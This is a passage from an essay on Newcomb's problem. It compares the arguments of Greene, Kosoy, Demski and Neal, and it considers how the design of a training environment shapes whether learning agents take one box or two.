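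His approach handles Bluecomb well. Suppose half of all people have blue eyes and an experimenter assigns decision theories at random. The people told to one-box average $500,000 and those told to two-box average $501,000, because adopting a theory doesn't change anyone's eyes. Greene similarly concludes that a person who would enjoy smoking, and has learned that a lesion rather than smoking causes cancer, should smoke, because neither her choice nor her theory affects the lesion. Wells's comparison with Newcomb's problem therefore works only if adopting a different theory wouldn't change the brain feature that the predictor scans for. If it would, Greene's second experiment favours one-boxing.

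Greene prefers that experiment because he finds it odd to treat rationality as a handicap. He argues that among people with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, those who tend to do best should count as the most rational. He also rejects the suggestion that the predictor rewards irrationality, because it rewards predicted one-boxing, whatever theory leads to it.

A two-boxer can answer that the person at the table can no longer adopt a theory before the forecast. Greene's approach has a similar limit. If the forecast was made before the agent was born, no theory the agent adopts can affect it, and he says that an experiment on such a case would test an "agent generator" instead of the agent. Even in the ordinary case, his reason for varying theories is an argument about what rationality is for. The results don't supply that reason, because each experiment's answer depends on which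 variable it changes.

Anyone who builds a training environment has to choose a variable as well. They do it by deciding what the reward gives credit to and what the predictor reads:

- If single actions get the credit and the predictor reads a settled policy, two-boxing wins by $1,000, as when the act varies.
- If single actions get the credit and the forecast matches them 99% of the time, one-boxing wins by $979,000, as in the evidential experiment.
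- If whole policies or whole learners get the credit, always one-boxing beats always two-boxing by $999,000 under a policy-reading predictor, as when the decision theory varies.

Oesterheld's proof about agents that repeat what worked and Albert and Heiner's model of evolving types also depend on such a choice. A finding that trained agents one-box, or that they two-box, therefore partly reflects what their designer decided to compare. In the third case, the finding may not describe a choice the agent had, since the designer picked the program before the forecast and the program only ran.

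### Models that an agent could have learned

Schmidt-Petri gave different answers to the one-shot and repeated problems, which assumes that each question makes sense by itself. Vanessa Kosoy doubts this in a comment on Finnveden's post. She objects that philosophers give the agent a finished model of the world, such as a causal diagram, and then ask what it should do. She thinks a model of a given kind has meaning only together with a method for learning models of that kind. An agent has to learn that the predictor is accurate, and learning normally takes a sequence of experiences. From repeated Newcomb problems, it learns the model in which one-boxing causes the money to be there.

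If she is right, a two-boxer who appeals to the true causal structure relies on knowledge that an agent in this position couldn't have. The repeated problem would then be the proper way to ask the question.

But agents can learn about causes from other situations. Someone who has handled thousands of ordinary boxes knows that reaching for one doesn't change what is inside another. Nozick's chooser also has evidence from other people's choices.

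A training environment could teach the two-boxer's point. Suppose a machine replaces the agent's choice with a random one in 5% of episodes, after the predictor has forecast the agent's own choice, and the agent can see when this happens. In those episodes, two-boxing pays $1,000 more on average, while in all the others, one-boxing is correlated with a full box. The agent can learn both facts, but it still has to decide which should guide its choice when the machine doesn't intervene, so making the model learnable doesn't settle the dispute.

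*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* explains that the strongest guarantees for agents that update probabilities assume that the true environment is among their initial hypotheses. An environment with a predictor at least as complex as the agent is unlikely to be among those hypotheses, so the agent may become confident in a wrong model however many episodes it sees.

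Chris Leong raised a different objection in the same discussion. People use calculus to find the volume of a sphere without having to believe that space is infinitely divisible. A philosopher may likewise separate deciding from learning because the simplification is useful, without believing that real agents can separate them.

### A history made of thoughts

*In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Abram Demski, 2018) argues that even a decision someone faces only once has a kind of history. In his example, a chess player considers moving a bishop, imagines the rest of the game, sees that the move loses, and chooses another. The real game depends on the imagined one, so in a sense the imagined game came first, although nobody played it. Demski calls this ordering logical time. He offers it as an informal aid to intuition and warns readers not to take it too seriously.

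An agent facing a hard decision can think through similar problems that are small enough to work out, including the same problem faced by players who have had less time to think. It can then use the results as if they came from earlier rounds. Demski concludes that two agents who reason this way can play tit-for-tat in a prisoner's dilemma they face only once, with each cooperating if the other cooperated in the smaller games. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor could base its forecast on how simpler versions of the agent choose, and the agent could study those versions too.

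Demski acknowledges that a history doesn't guarantee cooperation, since nearly constant defection can also be stable. He discusses agents based on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. These agents learn from similar cases, but each considers only the payoff of its present decision, which leads to worse results even for that decision. With an imagined history, as with a real one, we still have to decide whether to evaluate the act or the whole way of choosing.

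A commenter on the post, dranorter, asked when agents would have any reason to imagine compatible histories. Two prisoners who remember the same real rounds can respond to each other, but if they only imagine earlier rounds, one may picture a rival who always cooperated and the other a rival who never did.

Another reader asked why players couldn't learn the answer to a single-shot game by playing it repeatedly without remembering earlier games. Demski answered that an agent with no memory can't learn. If it does learn, its learning method can contain a strategy for the whole series. In chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A learner could keep going straight because this teaches the other driver to swerve. A designer who wants each training episode to stand in for a single choice faces the same difficulty, since whatever lets the agent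 learn across episodes may also let it follow a strategy for the whole series.

Neal argues that even a single episode can contain two choices, one made by the real person and one by a simulation of them. He reasons that forecasts can be nearly perfect only if the predictor simulates the person's thoughts. If a mind depends on how a process works and not on what it is made of, the simulated person has the same experience as the real one, so the chooser can't tell which they are. Suppose they consider both equally likely and care about the money the real person gets. One-boxing then has a one in two chance of causing the box to be full, for an expected gain of $500,000, while two-boxing has a one in two chance of gaining $1,000, for an expected gain of $500. Neal concludes that causal decision theory recommends one-boxing here. He also shows that choosing at random may be the best plan if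 the predictor runs several unreliable simulations.

This reasoning works only if the chooser can wonder whether they are the copy, which a program with two running averages cannot do. Neal defends two-boxing when the predictor relies on statistical patterns in people's behaviour, a kind of predictor he considers feasible now.

### A predictor that is right the first time

Kosoy told Demski that an agent should take both boxes if it barely values its next meeting with the predictor. Demski then supposed that the predictor had studied the agent's source code and was likely to be right in the first round.

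The difference is large. Take a discount factor of 0.0005, which is below the threshold of 0.001 for one-boxing against a predictor that copies the previous choice. Let the predictor do this from the second round onwards. The discounted totals, to the nearest hundred dollars, depend on how it fills the first box:

| First box | Always one-box | Always two-box |
|---|---|---|
| Always empty | $500 | $1,000 |
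| Always full | $1,000,500 | $1,001,000 |
| Filled according to an accurate forecast | $1,000,500 | $1,000 |

If the first box doesn't depend on the agent, two-boxing is better by about $500 and reflects what the agent wants. Demski agreed with Kosoy about that case. If the first forecast is accurate, the one-boxer is already ahead by $999,000 in round one, before any discounting applies, so impatience can't explain why an agent would prefer to be the two-boxer. Demski thought two-boxing was an error in this case.

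Kosoy replied that Demski's agent had far more computing power than the predictor, so it could work out the forecast and do the opposite, which would make an accurate first forecast impossible. Demski answered that the agent could do this but had no motive to. Kosoy also asked how the agent would know that the predictor gets the first round right. If it had learned this from meeting many other predictors, it would also have learned a model in which one-boxing causes predictors to cooperate, and it would one-box anyway.

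The second reply matters more, but it changes the case. Demski asked about an agent that works out the predictor's accuracy from the source code, and an agent with a record of earlier predictors has a history again. The $999,000 doesn't prove him right about the error either, because it is the difference between two agents' payoffs as judged before the forecast. After the forecast, either agent would get $1,000 more from this round by taking both boxes, and the discount is so steep that the later loss is worth only $500 to it.

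Demski's own solution relies on the fact that thinking takes time. An agent could commit to one-boxing early, while a slower predictor can still follow its reasoning. To learn when this is worth doing, it could spend the first part of its thinking time training itself on smaller random problems, trying in each to maximise only that problem's score. Each score comes from a complete run of both agent and predictor, so it reflects any effect an early commitment has on the forecast. The agent might still notice the pattern too late, and Demski conceded that two-boxing would then probably be the best it could do.

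Kosoy found this "sort of reasonable" and sketched a version for an agent that learns over many rounds. The predictor simulates the agent at the start of each round and succeeds unless the agent runs programs that take too much computation for the predictor to simulate. The agent can then learn that if it avoids such programs and cooperates, the predictor cooperates too.

### One trial with no feedback

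Demski's self-training suggests an experiment that a designer could run from outside. The agent trains on other tasks and then faces Newcomb's problem once, without a reward. It has to be able to read a description of the rules, because it will have no chance to discover them by trial and error. The steps are:

1. Train the agent on a set of tasks that doesn't include Newcomb's problem.
2. Stop the training, make the forecast, and fill the opaque box or leave it empty.
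3. State the rules and the predictor's accuracy, then record the agent's choice without showing it the result.
4. Repeat this with fresh copies that know nothing of one another.

This restores all four features of the one-shot problem, as long as the designer doesn't use the results to decide which agents to keep. The agent still has payoffs from similar tasks, and they are what make the trial informative about how it generalises:

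| Training tasks | If it takes one box | If it takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts matched the agent's actions | It carried the link between action and reward over to a new case | It saw this case as different, or didn't connect it with the training |
| Forecasts came from its policy, and single actions got the credit | It relied on something beyond those rewards, such as the stated accuracy | It carried over a preference for the extra sure payoff |
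| No predictors | It gave weight to the forecast without ever having earned anything by doing so | It treated the boxes as it would any others with fixed contents |

These readings need controls, since an agent may take one box because it likes large prizes or has learned to turn down small ones. The designer can tell other copies that a coin toss decided the contents, like the random wheel in Naito and Shirado's first study. Copies that still take one box aren't responding to a forecast. If the copies told about the coin toss stop taking one box, Wells's light problem would help to explain the original one-boxing. An agent that compares policies looks at the light and takes the box for free, while one that follows the link between single actions and rewards pays $2,000 to avoid looking.

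Keeping Newcomb's problem out of the training tasks doesn't make it new to a language model. It would be new to a program trained from scratch, but that program would need to train on many other tasks before it could understand the problem's description.

Suppose 95% of the copies take one box after training with action-matching predictors. A one-boxer will say the copies learned the right lesson. A two-boxer will say they misapplied a habit to a box that was already full or empty, and that each one-boxing copy left $1,000 behind. If training without predictors produced 95% two-boxing, the two-boxer would approve and the one-boxer would say the copies had misapplied a habit. The designer might get either result by changing the training tasks, which is a good reason not to use the copies' choices to settle the question.

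Scoring the trial wouldn't settle the one-shot question either, because the winner depends on the score and nothing in the trial shows which score to use. With an accurate predictor, the one-boxing copies win by nearly a million dollars if the score is the money each copy collected. If the score is how little of the available money each copy left behind, the two-boxing copies win by $1,000.
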